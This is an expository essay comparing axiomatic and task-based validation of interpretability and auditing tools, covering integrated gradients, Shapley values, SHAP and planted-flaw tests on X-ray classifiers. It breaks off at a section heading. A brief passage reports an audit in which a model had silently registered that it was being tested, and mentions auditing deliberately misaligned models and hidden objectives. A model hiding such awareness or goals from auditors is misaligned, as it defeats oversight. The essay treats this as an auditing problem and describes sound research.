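# Axioms or Task Tests: Two Ways to Validate Tools for Interpreting and Auditing AI Models

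## What it means to validate a tool for understanding or auditing a model

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine learning model produces the outputs it does. Auditing is the related practice of searching a model for faults, often before a company releases it. A tool is a method that helps with either, and to validate a tool is to show that it works. Researchers disagree about how to do that. Some start from axioms, which are formal properties that every acceptable tool of a given kind must have. Others prefer task tests, in which they give someone a job with a known right answer and measure whether the tool helps.

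These tools are needed because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained model may work well for reasons its makers would reject. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for explanations comes from "incompleteness", meaning that no one can list in advance every situation in which a complex system may fail or every bias it may have picked up. They see no need for explanation where mistakes have minor consequences or where people already trust a system after long use, and they give sorting mail by postal code as one example.

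### A classifier that relies on a hospital tag

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861. A network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

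Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. To see whether the pneumonia detectors exploited such cues, the researchers varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When it was equally common at both, a network scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show how much of any single diagnosis came from the token, because most regions of the image carried some trace of the hospital.

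Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, removed that uncertainty by building the fault themselves. They took X-rays of children's hands, pasted a hospital tag onto those of children before puberty, and trained a classifier to sort the images by bone age. This is a planted flaw, a fault that testers deliberately train into a model so that they know what a tool should find.

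They also confirmed that the classifier had learned the flaw. They took untagged images that it put in other classes, added the tag, and measured the share that moved into the pre-puberty class. They counted a classifier as flawed if this share was above 85%, and as normal if the share stayed below 10% for every class and for each of the three artefacts they tried: the tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

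### The tools

The usual tool for an image classifier is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. On an X-ray the parts are pixels, and the scores form a heatmap over the picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the scores relative to a baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of whatever might have caused the prediction. For images, the paper uses a black image. If the bone-age classifier really relies on the tag, the heatmap should ideally be bright over the tag and dark elsewhere.

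Other tools work on a model's internals. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single features will match things people have words for. In the bone-age classifier, a researcher might find a feature that is active only on tagged images. Tools that read or change activations are white-box tools, while black-box tools use only inputs and outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most tools for detecting and controlling behaviour from the inside need a learned dictionary or labelled examples of their own. The tool is therefore often a learned system that can itself go wrong.

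Much of the current work concerns language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the AI company Anthropic now wants its tools to find the causes of misbehaviour and to catch it during training and use. Lindsey worries that black-box monitoring will become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, wants to be able to ask whether a model has an objective it would not disclose.

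Anthropic has already used one white-box tool on questions of this sort. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into a text description and one that turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the activation closely, but does not directly reward true descriptions. Even so, during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested without mentioning it. The researchers had no answer key for what the model had registered, but they checked those cases with independent methods.

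### A faulty tool or a strange model

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might run an attribution method on the bone-age classifier and get a heatmap with a bright patch in the corner. The classifier may rely on the tag, or it may ignore the tag and the method may brighten any sharp-edged lettering. A heatmap that is bright over the finger bones is also ambiguous, since the classifier may be sound or the method may have missed its reliance on the tag.

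Asking whether a heatmap looks sensible does not validate it, because people's opinions about what a classifier ought to use are poor evidence of what it does use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

False alarms of this kind do happen. Adebayo and colleagues gave normal classifiers tagged images and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their similarity scale runs from near 0 for two random images to 1 for identical ones, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. On the bone-age task, four attribution methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61, which means the heatmaps partly marked a tag that the classifiers hardly used.

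Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method. Adebayo and colleagues instead made a model whose behaviour they already knew, so any mismatch between the tool's output and that behaviour had to be an error in the tool. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved towards testing too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) want to measure progress by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

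The distinction is easiest to see on a single heatmap. Suppose the flawed classifier gives a tagged X-ray a 0.95 probability of belonging to the pre-puberty class, and gives the black baseline image 0.05. The axiom of completeness requires the scores of all the pixels to add up to the difference, 0.90. If a method's scores total only 0.60, it has left 0.30 unaccounted for, and one can see that without knowing anything about tags or bones. But completeness constrains only the total, so a heatmap with 0.80 on the tag and 0.10 on the bones passes, and so does one with the two figures swapped.

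Other axioms constrain how scores are assigned to individual features. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(a), if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any feature that the output does not depend on. A method that satisfies Sensitivity(b) therefore cannot wrongly flag a tag that has no effect on the classifier. But a real network's output is seldom completely independent of a feature. The tag may still change a few of a "normal" classifier's answers, and in that case Sensitivity(b) does not constrain the tag's score. Axioms do have the advantage of generality, since a proof that a method satisfies completeness covers every input and every network that meets the proof's conditions.

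A task test of the same heatmap would measure people's decisions instead of checking the sum. The testers would prepare one flawed and one normal classifier, give people the heatmaps without saying which is which, and ask whether they would deploy each classifier. The tool passes if people reject the flawed classifier and accept the normal one. That result is directly relevant to what the engineer needs, but only for classifiers, artefacts and people similar to those in the test.

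### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a diagnostic aid. They recommend comparing the tool's explanations with explanations written by other people, based on how much each helps. Human-grounded evaluation keeps human subjects but simplifies the task, so that lay people can do it at lower cost. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, cite an experiment in which crowd workers used explanations to pick the better of several text classifiers. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal definition as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. One such measure hides the parts of an image that an attribution method marks as important and records how far the classifier's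 accuracy falls.

Axioms belong at the functionally grounded level and are its purest case, since checking one may take only a proof and no data. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. On that view, a formal criterion is justified by earlier human studies. Sundararajan and colleagues instead justify their axioms by reasoning about what it means to assign credit for an output to its inputs. Whether someone wants a user study before trusting an axiom will depend on whether they find that reasoning convincing.

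Task tests are harder to place in the 2017 scheme. A trial with radiologists deciding whether to adopt the bone-age classifier would be application-grounded. Adebayo and colleagues ran a human-grounded version, with 200 participants judging classifiers of dog breeds. Their similarity scores for heatmaps need no participants and so count as functionally grounded, even though they depend on a planted answer just as the user study does. Whether a test involves people is therefore a poor way to tell the two schools apart. In a newer test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and agents with the text descriptions did better than agents without them. The scheme has no obvious category for this test, because the job was fairly realistic but no human did it.

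### Faithful, useful, and useful for unknown faults

"The tool works" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Validating a tool can mean showing that it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue for asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it must depart from the model somewhere, and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

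Validating a tool can also mean showing that it is useful because people do some job better with it. An explanation can be faithful without being useful. For example, a complete printout of the 6,963,081 parameters in one of the networks that Zech and colleagues trained would describe the network's computation exactly but would not help a doctor.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool for a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. An X-ray version would mark random bits of bone on correct answers and random bits of background on wrong ones. These heatmaps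 could help a doctor decide when to trust the classifier, but they would not help an engineer find out whether it relied on the tag. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance should not count as evidence of faithfulness. The example is extreme, but any link between how convincing an explanation looks and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

The third meaning, which matters most to an auditor, is that the tool helps someone find a fault they did not already suspect. An engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can put it on some images, compute heatmaps for the pre-puberty class, and look at the corner. Adebayo and colleagues found that this works tolerably well on the flawed bone-age classifiers, where the heatmaps matched the ideal map with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. For the blurred background, the methods did poorly even when the testers knew what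 to look for.

Their user study removed the hint. Participants rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a classifier for use. Without a warning about possible artefacts, the median rating for flawed classifiers was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 for people who saw only the predictions. The explanations made people somewhat warier, but a 3 is neutral, and an auditor needs a tool that leads people to reject flawed classifiers. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. It stayed at 3 for heatmaps and for rankings of influential training images. TCAV's success almost had to depend on the hint, because someone has to think of the tag before they can test for it.

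It is less clear whether the fault lies in the explanations or in people's ability to use them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses information theory to measure how much explanations reveal about a model's reliance on a spurious signal, and reports a significant amount even when nobody knows the signal in advance. Adebayo and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. On untagged hand X-rays, heatmaps from flawed and normal classifiers had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But an engineer auditing a single classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and would not know which differences to worry about.

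## The case for stating requirements first: axioms for feature attribution

People who start from axioms want to prove that an attribution method avoids certain errors before an engineer uses it. With that proof, the engineer has more reason to treat an odd heatmap as evidence about the classifier.

### Confused sources of error

Sundararajan and colleagues came to this position after looking at the tests other researchers were using. One test disturbs the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. But the output may fall only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. A network may really use the surroundings, though. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the leaf also received high scores. On the flawed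 bone-age classifier, this test, with a box around the bones, would penalise a heatmap for marking the hospital tag, which an auditor needs it to mark.

A poor result in a perturbation test could come from the perturbed data, the model or the attribution method. A proof about the method avoids this confusion because it uses neither data nor a trained model.

Their paper includes a small example of how this can help. They applied their method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, and several atoms in one molecule received identical scores even though they had different neighbours. They looked for the cause in the network and found that its architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, contributed identically. Someone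 with less trust in the method might have blamed the heatmap and stopped. The axioms only made it reasonable to look for the cause in the network, and inspecting the architecture confirmed it.

Axioms also help when methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Resolving that much disagreement requires a definition of correct attribution, which experiments alone don't provide.

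Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their approach rules out artefacts of the method. Strictly, I would say only that it rules out artefacts that would violate one of the axioms.

 A method can satisfy the whole list and still go wrong in a way that the list doesn't cover.

### The six axioms

Write $F$ for the function that a network computes, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline input. In this notation, Completeness requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Other papers call Sensitivity(b) Dummy. Besides Completeness and the two Sensitivity axioms, the 2017 paper uses three more requirements:

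- Implementation Invariance: if two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions are the same.
- Linearity: the attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes $F$, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Popular methods break some of the six axioms, even though all six look mild. The simplest attribution method multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value, which practitioners already inspect. The method can fail Sensitivity(a) when applied to a network. One example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises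 from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output increases from 0 to 1, and only $x$ has changed. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so the method attributes none of the increase to $x$.

DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, avoids flat spots by comparing whole changes between the baseline and the input. It then fails Implementation Invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

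$$A(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$B(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Networks $A$ and $B$ give the same output for every input. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), that output rises from 0 to 1. In network $A$, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1 and reports (1.5, −0.5). In network $B$, the same quantity rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT reports (2, −1) without halving. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking Completeness would not reveal the discrepancy.

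### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose follows from one idea. Instead of taking the gradient only at the input, move in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collect the gradient all the way along. The points on the line are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

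$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating this rate gives the total change, $F(x) - F(x')$. It is already a sum with one term per feature, so the method takes each term as that feature's score:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Completeness holds by construction. Each feature's attribution is multiplied by the difference between its input and baseline values, so a feature with the same value in both gets zero. If only one feature differs, Completeness therefore gives it the whole change in output, as Sensitivity(a) requires. A feature that $F$ does not depend on has a gradient of zero everywhere, so it also gets zero. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear, and Implementation Invariance holds because the formula uses only the gradient of the function.

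For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which usually comes within 5% of the right total. Engineers can also use completeness to check this calculation easily. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and using more points if the two don't match.

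The original proof of Completeness assumed too little about the function being explained. The 2017 paper required only that it be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, note that the calculus theorem behind the proof assumes a smooth function, and networks with ReLUs have corners. They add a limit on how steep the function can get and require it to be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Ordinary networks meet the limit on steepness, but a path can still run along a corner. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined for that path.

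### Shapley values and SHAP

The other main axiomatic approach comes from game theory. Suppose a set $N$ of $n$ players can form groups, and a function $v$ gives the value of each group $S$, with $v = 0$ for the empty group. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide $v(N)$ among the players. A player's Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

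The bracket is what player $i$ adds to group $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds over all orders of arrival.

To apply this to a model, we treat the features as the players. For example, the flawed bone-age classifier might give a tagged X-ray a probability of 0.95, and 0.05 when both the tag and the bones are blacked out. It might give 0.85 with only the tag visible and 0.35 with only the bones visible. The tag then adds 0.80 if it is revealed first and 0.60 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.70. The bones add 0.30 or 0.10, which averages to 0.20. The two values add up to the total change of 0.90.

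Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to $v(N)$. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. Dummy requires a share of zero for a player who adds nothing to any group. Linearity requires the shares in a weighted sum of games to be the same weighted sum of the shares in the individual games. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains that, for a model that averages several smaller models, Linearity means that one can combine the smaller models' attributions.

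The proof starts with a game in which a group is worth 1 if it contains every member of a particular team and 0 otherwise. Dummy requires that players outside the team get nothing, and Symmetry and Efficiency require that the team's members split the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, so Linearity determines the split in all other games.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this result. Most models can't run with features missing, so Lundberg and Lee defined the output for a group of known features as the model's average output over inputs that share those features' values. The scores then add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. An exact calculation needs a value for each of the $2^n$ groups, so their Kernel SHAP algorithm samples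 groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. If every group is included, their choice of weights makes the coefficients exactly the Shapley values.

### Do the axioms single out one method?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree on a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). If absent features are set to their baseline values, either feature alone gives an output of 0 and both together give 1, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/2.

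Both methods satisfy all six axioms. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, because his Symmetry axiom is stronger than the one in the 2017 paper. In the game, each feature is worthless without the other, so the two are interchangeable and his axiom requires them to share equally. The 2017 axiom applies only when the two features have equal values, and here the values are 1 and 3.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". The choice depends on how the scores will be used. If the aim is to raise the output a little, only $x_1$ matters, so (1, 0) is the useful answer. If the aim is to know what the output depended on, 1/2 each seems better, since setting either feature to zero would eliminate the output.

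Integrated gradients has another drawback on this function. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to $x_1$, and at (1.01, 1) it all goes to $x_2$, although the output is 1 in both cases. The Shapley answer is 1/2 each at both points. None of the six axioms rules out this kind of instability. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that it can arise in networks with ReLU or max functions.

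The 2017 paper acknowledged the Shapley alternative but set it aside, partly because of the computation it requires. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in even a single order would take 10,000 runs of the network. The paper's uniqueness claim was about path methods, which collect gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, straight or not. Lerma and Lucas illustrate these methods with the function $x_1 x_2$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The path is drawn inside the unit square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. The area under the path is the score for $x_1$, and the area above it is the score for $x_2$. The areas always add up to 1, so every path satisfies Completeness, but a path that bows to one side gives unequal scores to two features that play identical roles.

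On this basis the 2017 paper made two claims, neither of which is true as stated. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity(b), Linearity and Completeness. The second is that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies Symmetry.

The claim about path methods relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, a larger demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that a network's output can go down as well as up, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. This allows paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes. Consider a path for $x_1 x_2$ that starts at (0, 0), goes once anticlockwise round the unit square, and then continues along the bottom and up the right side to (1, 1). It gives $x_1$ a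 score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores still add up to 1, but the score for $x_1$ is negative even though the function never falls when $x_1$ rises.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative score. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with Completeness, Linearity and Sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never double back. This is a theorem, but the class it describes is large and includes both integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation above.

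The claim about Symmetry fails for a different reason. The axiom applies only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values, as Lerma and Lucas point out. A method can therefore follow a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and still satisfy the axiom. Lerma and Lucas admit that their example is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. That is probably enough for a practitioner to keep using the straight line, but a uniqueness theorem was attractive because it would have justified that choice without an appeal to simplicity.

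Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found that affine scale invariance closes the gap, while even a stronger Symmetry axiom would not. Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Under this axiom, the path must keep the same shape for every input and baseline, so it can't be straight in some cases and curved in others. They also prove uniqueness in several other ways.

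| Requirements | What satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Completeness, Linearity, Sensitivity(b), non-decreasing positivity | Every average of path methods whose paths never double back |
| A single path that never doubles back, Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated gradients only |
| Completeness, Linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients only |
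| Completeness, Linearity, Sensitivity(b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated gradients only |

If a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, whereas the Shapley calculation gives 170 and 46. Symmetric monotonicity applies when the output responds at least as steeply to one feature as to another everywhere between the baseline and the input. It requires the first feature's score per unit of change to be at least as large as the second's. In this example, the output always responds equally to the two features, so their scores per unit should be equal. Integrated gradients gives 36 for each, but the Shapley calculation gives 34 and 46.

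These repairs are sound, but the axioms that exclude rival methods are harder to justify. Most people would readily accept Completeness or Sensitivity(b), but neither excludes many rivals. Proportionality does, but it is much harder to see why an explanation of a neural network must obey it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that it looks more natural for dividing costs. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and suggest using the more distinctive axioms to decide where integrated gradients is the right choice.

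SHAP's uniqueness theorem also had a fault. Lundberg and Lee replaced Shapley's four axioms with three: the scores must add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every group. They believed that this made Symmetry redundant. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample, a rule that adds the three features of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes to the output. At the input (1, 1, 1), with absent features set close to zero, nearly all the credit goes to the last feature added. The rule satisfies all three axioms but is not the Shapley value. Restoring Symmetry fixes the theorem, but *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still relies on the faulty version, and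 Sarpong and Commey restate it.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

All of these theorems assume that someone has already chosen a baseline to compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice affects the result, again using $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions satisfy every axiom.

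Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero. Their black image fits that description, but any pixel that is black in the input matches the baseline, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird. An auditor would have the same problem with a classifier that relied on a black mark on an X-ray. Some researchers average the results over a black and a white baseline, or over many training images. Completeness then holds relative to the average output at the baselines, but researchers still have to choose which baselines to include.

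Being able to choose the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no score, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

The black image also brings back the problem with perturbation tests, because integrated gradients evaluates the network on darkened copies of the input, and such images may never have appeared in training. The Shapley calculation needs stranger inputs, with some pixels from the image and the rest black. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this as an objection to Shapley values, but it also applies to their own method to a lesser degree. Even when a method provably satisfies the axioms, the network may behave oddly on the inputs the method uses. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce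 the resulting noise. But two models may then get different paths, so the method no longer guarantees Linearity.

Shapley values have several competing definitions because there are several ways to treat a feature as absent. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish a version that sets absent features to a baseline, a version that averages over many baselines, and the conditional version, which averages the model's output over data that match the known features. The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly all the data have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is 2.5, but the input being explained is a rare one, $x = 5$, $y = 5$, with an output of 25. Knowing that $x$ is 5 is enough to infer that $y$ is 5, so the two features share the difference of 22.5 equally, and $x$ gets 11.25.

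Shapley's Dummy axiom still holds in this example, because $x$ does add something in the game. But Sensitivity(b), the corresponding statement about the model, fails, and that is the one an auditor cares about. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same failure on real data. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional version gave the ignored features nonzero scores, while the baseline version gave them zero. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, the conditional version gave every feature the same score, because any single value was then enough to identify the patient.

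This matters for shortcuts like the one Zech and colleagues studied. If a pneumonia detector ignores the hospital's metal token, but pneumonia is much more common at the hospital that uses it, images with the token will still have a higher average output, and the conditional version will credit the token. That is a false alarm for an engineer who wants to know whether the detector relies on the token, but the right answer for someone who wants to know what can be inferred from the token about the prediction.

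A serious argument for the conditional version is that it avoids evaluating the model on combinations of features that never occur. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as standard. By default, though, Kernel SHAP fills in absent features from reference data as though features were independent, so two people who report "SHAP values" may have computed different things. One response is to write axioms for the definition of absence too. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) states them for the model and the data distribution together. Its Dummy axiom requires a zero score only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on the feature. This makes the disagreement explicit, but people still have to decide whether to accept the weaker axiom.

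Even when features are independent, Linearity may be less helpful than it looks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The average output is zero for every group that is missing a feature, so the Shapley values are always equal. If the features are 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 1/3. But adding 1 to the feature with value 0.1 would raise the output by 10, while adding 1 to the feature with value 10 would raise it by only 0.1. The equal scores don't show which change would matter most.

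### Should the implementation matter?

Implementation Invariance is the axiom a person could most reasonably reject while accepting all the others. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that assigning credit for an output to the inputs makes no reference to how the network is built. Also, two sets of parameters can compute the same function, and training might settle on either one depending on where it started. It would be undesirable for the heatmap to depend on that starting point.

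Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that applies Shapley values one layer at a time, violates the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. The product is the same either way, so a measure of how much each number contributed to it should not depend on the brackets.

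However, an explanation of how the network reached its output has to include the brackets. Networks $A$ and $B$ above differ in the same way, since $A$ subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU on $x_1$ and $B$ subtracts it before. Any method that satisfies Implementation Invariance must give them the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network".

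Whether an auditor should want Implementation Invariance depends on the fault they are looking for. The axiom seems right for checking whether a classifier relies on a hospital tag, which depends on what its output would be with and without the tag. Two classifiers with identical outputs on every input rely on the tag equally. Two classifiers that agree only on every test image may still differ on images nobody tried, and the axiom does not require the same attributions for them. The input-output function is not enough to answer questions about the process, such as whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, or how it would respond to further training. Two networks that compute the same function can change in different ways when someone retrains them.

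One can keep the axiom for inputs and drop it for internal parts. An extension of integrated gradients measures how much of a feature's score flows through each neuron in a layer. These amounts add up to the feature's original score, so equivalent networks have the same totals but can have different breakdowns. Lundstrom and colleagues note that as the input moves in a straight line, the neurons' activations may rise and fall, tracing a path that doubles back. Banning such paths may be sensible for inputs, but it would exclude a useful method for neurons, so axioms for internal explanations need their own justification.

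Lundstrom and colleagues relied on an experiment to support their own version of this extension. They took a photograph of two traffic lights, ranked the neurons in one layer by their contribution to the region around the right-hand light, and switched off the top 1%. The network's confidence rose from 0.9809 to 0.9958, and the heatmap moved to the left-hand light. When they ranked neurons by their contribution to the whole image instead, confidence fell to 0.9391 and the heatmap scattered. This is decent evidence that the first ranking picked out neurons tied to the region around the right-hand light. But they used integrated gradients both to rank the neurons and to draw the heatmaps, so an error common to both steps could have gone unnoticed.

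## Requirements for explanations of a model's internals: faithfulness and hierarchy

An attribution score measures how much a neuron contributed to an output, but not what the neuron does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps by which a network computes its output, and they make more specific claims, such as "these neurons hold the sum of the first two numbers". That claim is true only if the neurons' activations encode the sum and the rest of the network uses them as the sum.

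A probe, a small model trained to predict a value such as a sum from a network's activations, can show that the activations contain that information but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. To learn what a network uses, one has to change its activations and see how the output changes.

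### Swapping internal values between inputs

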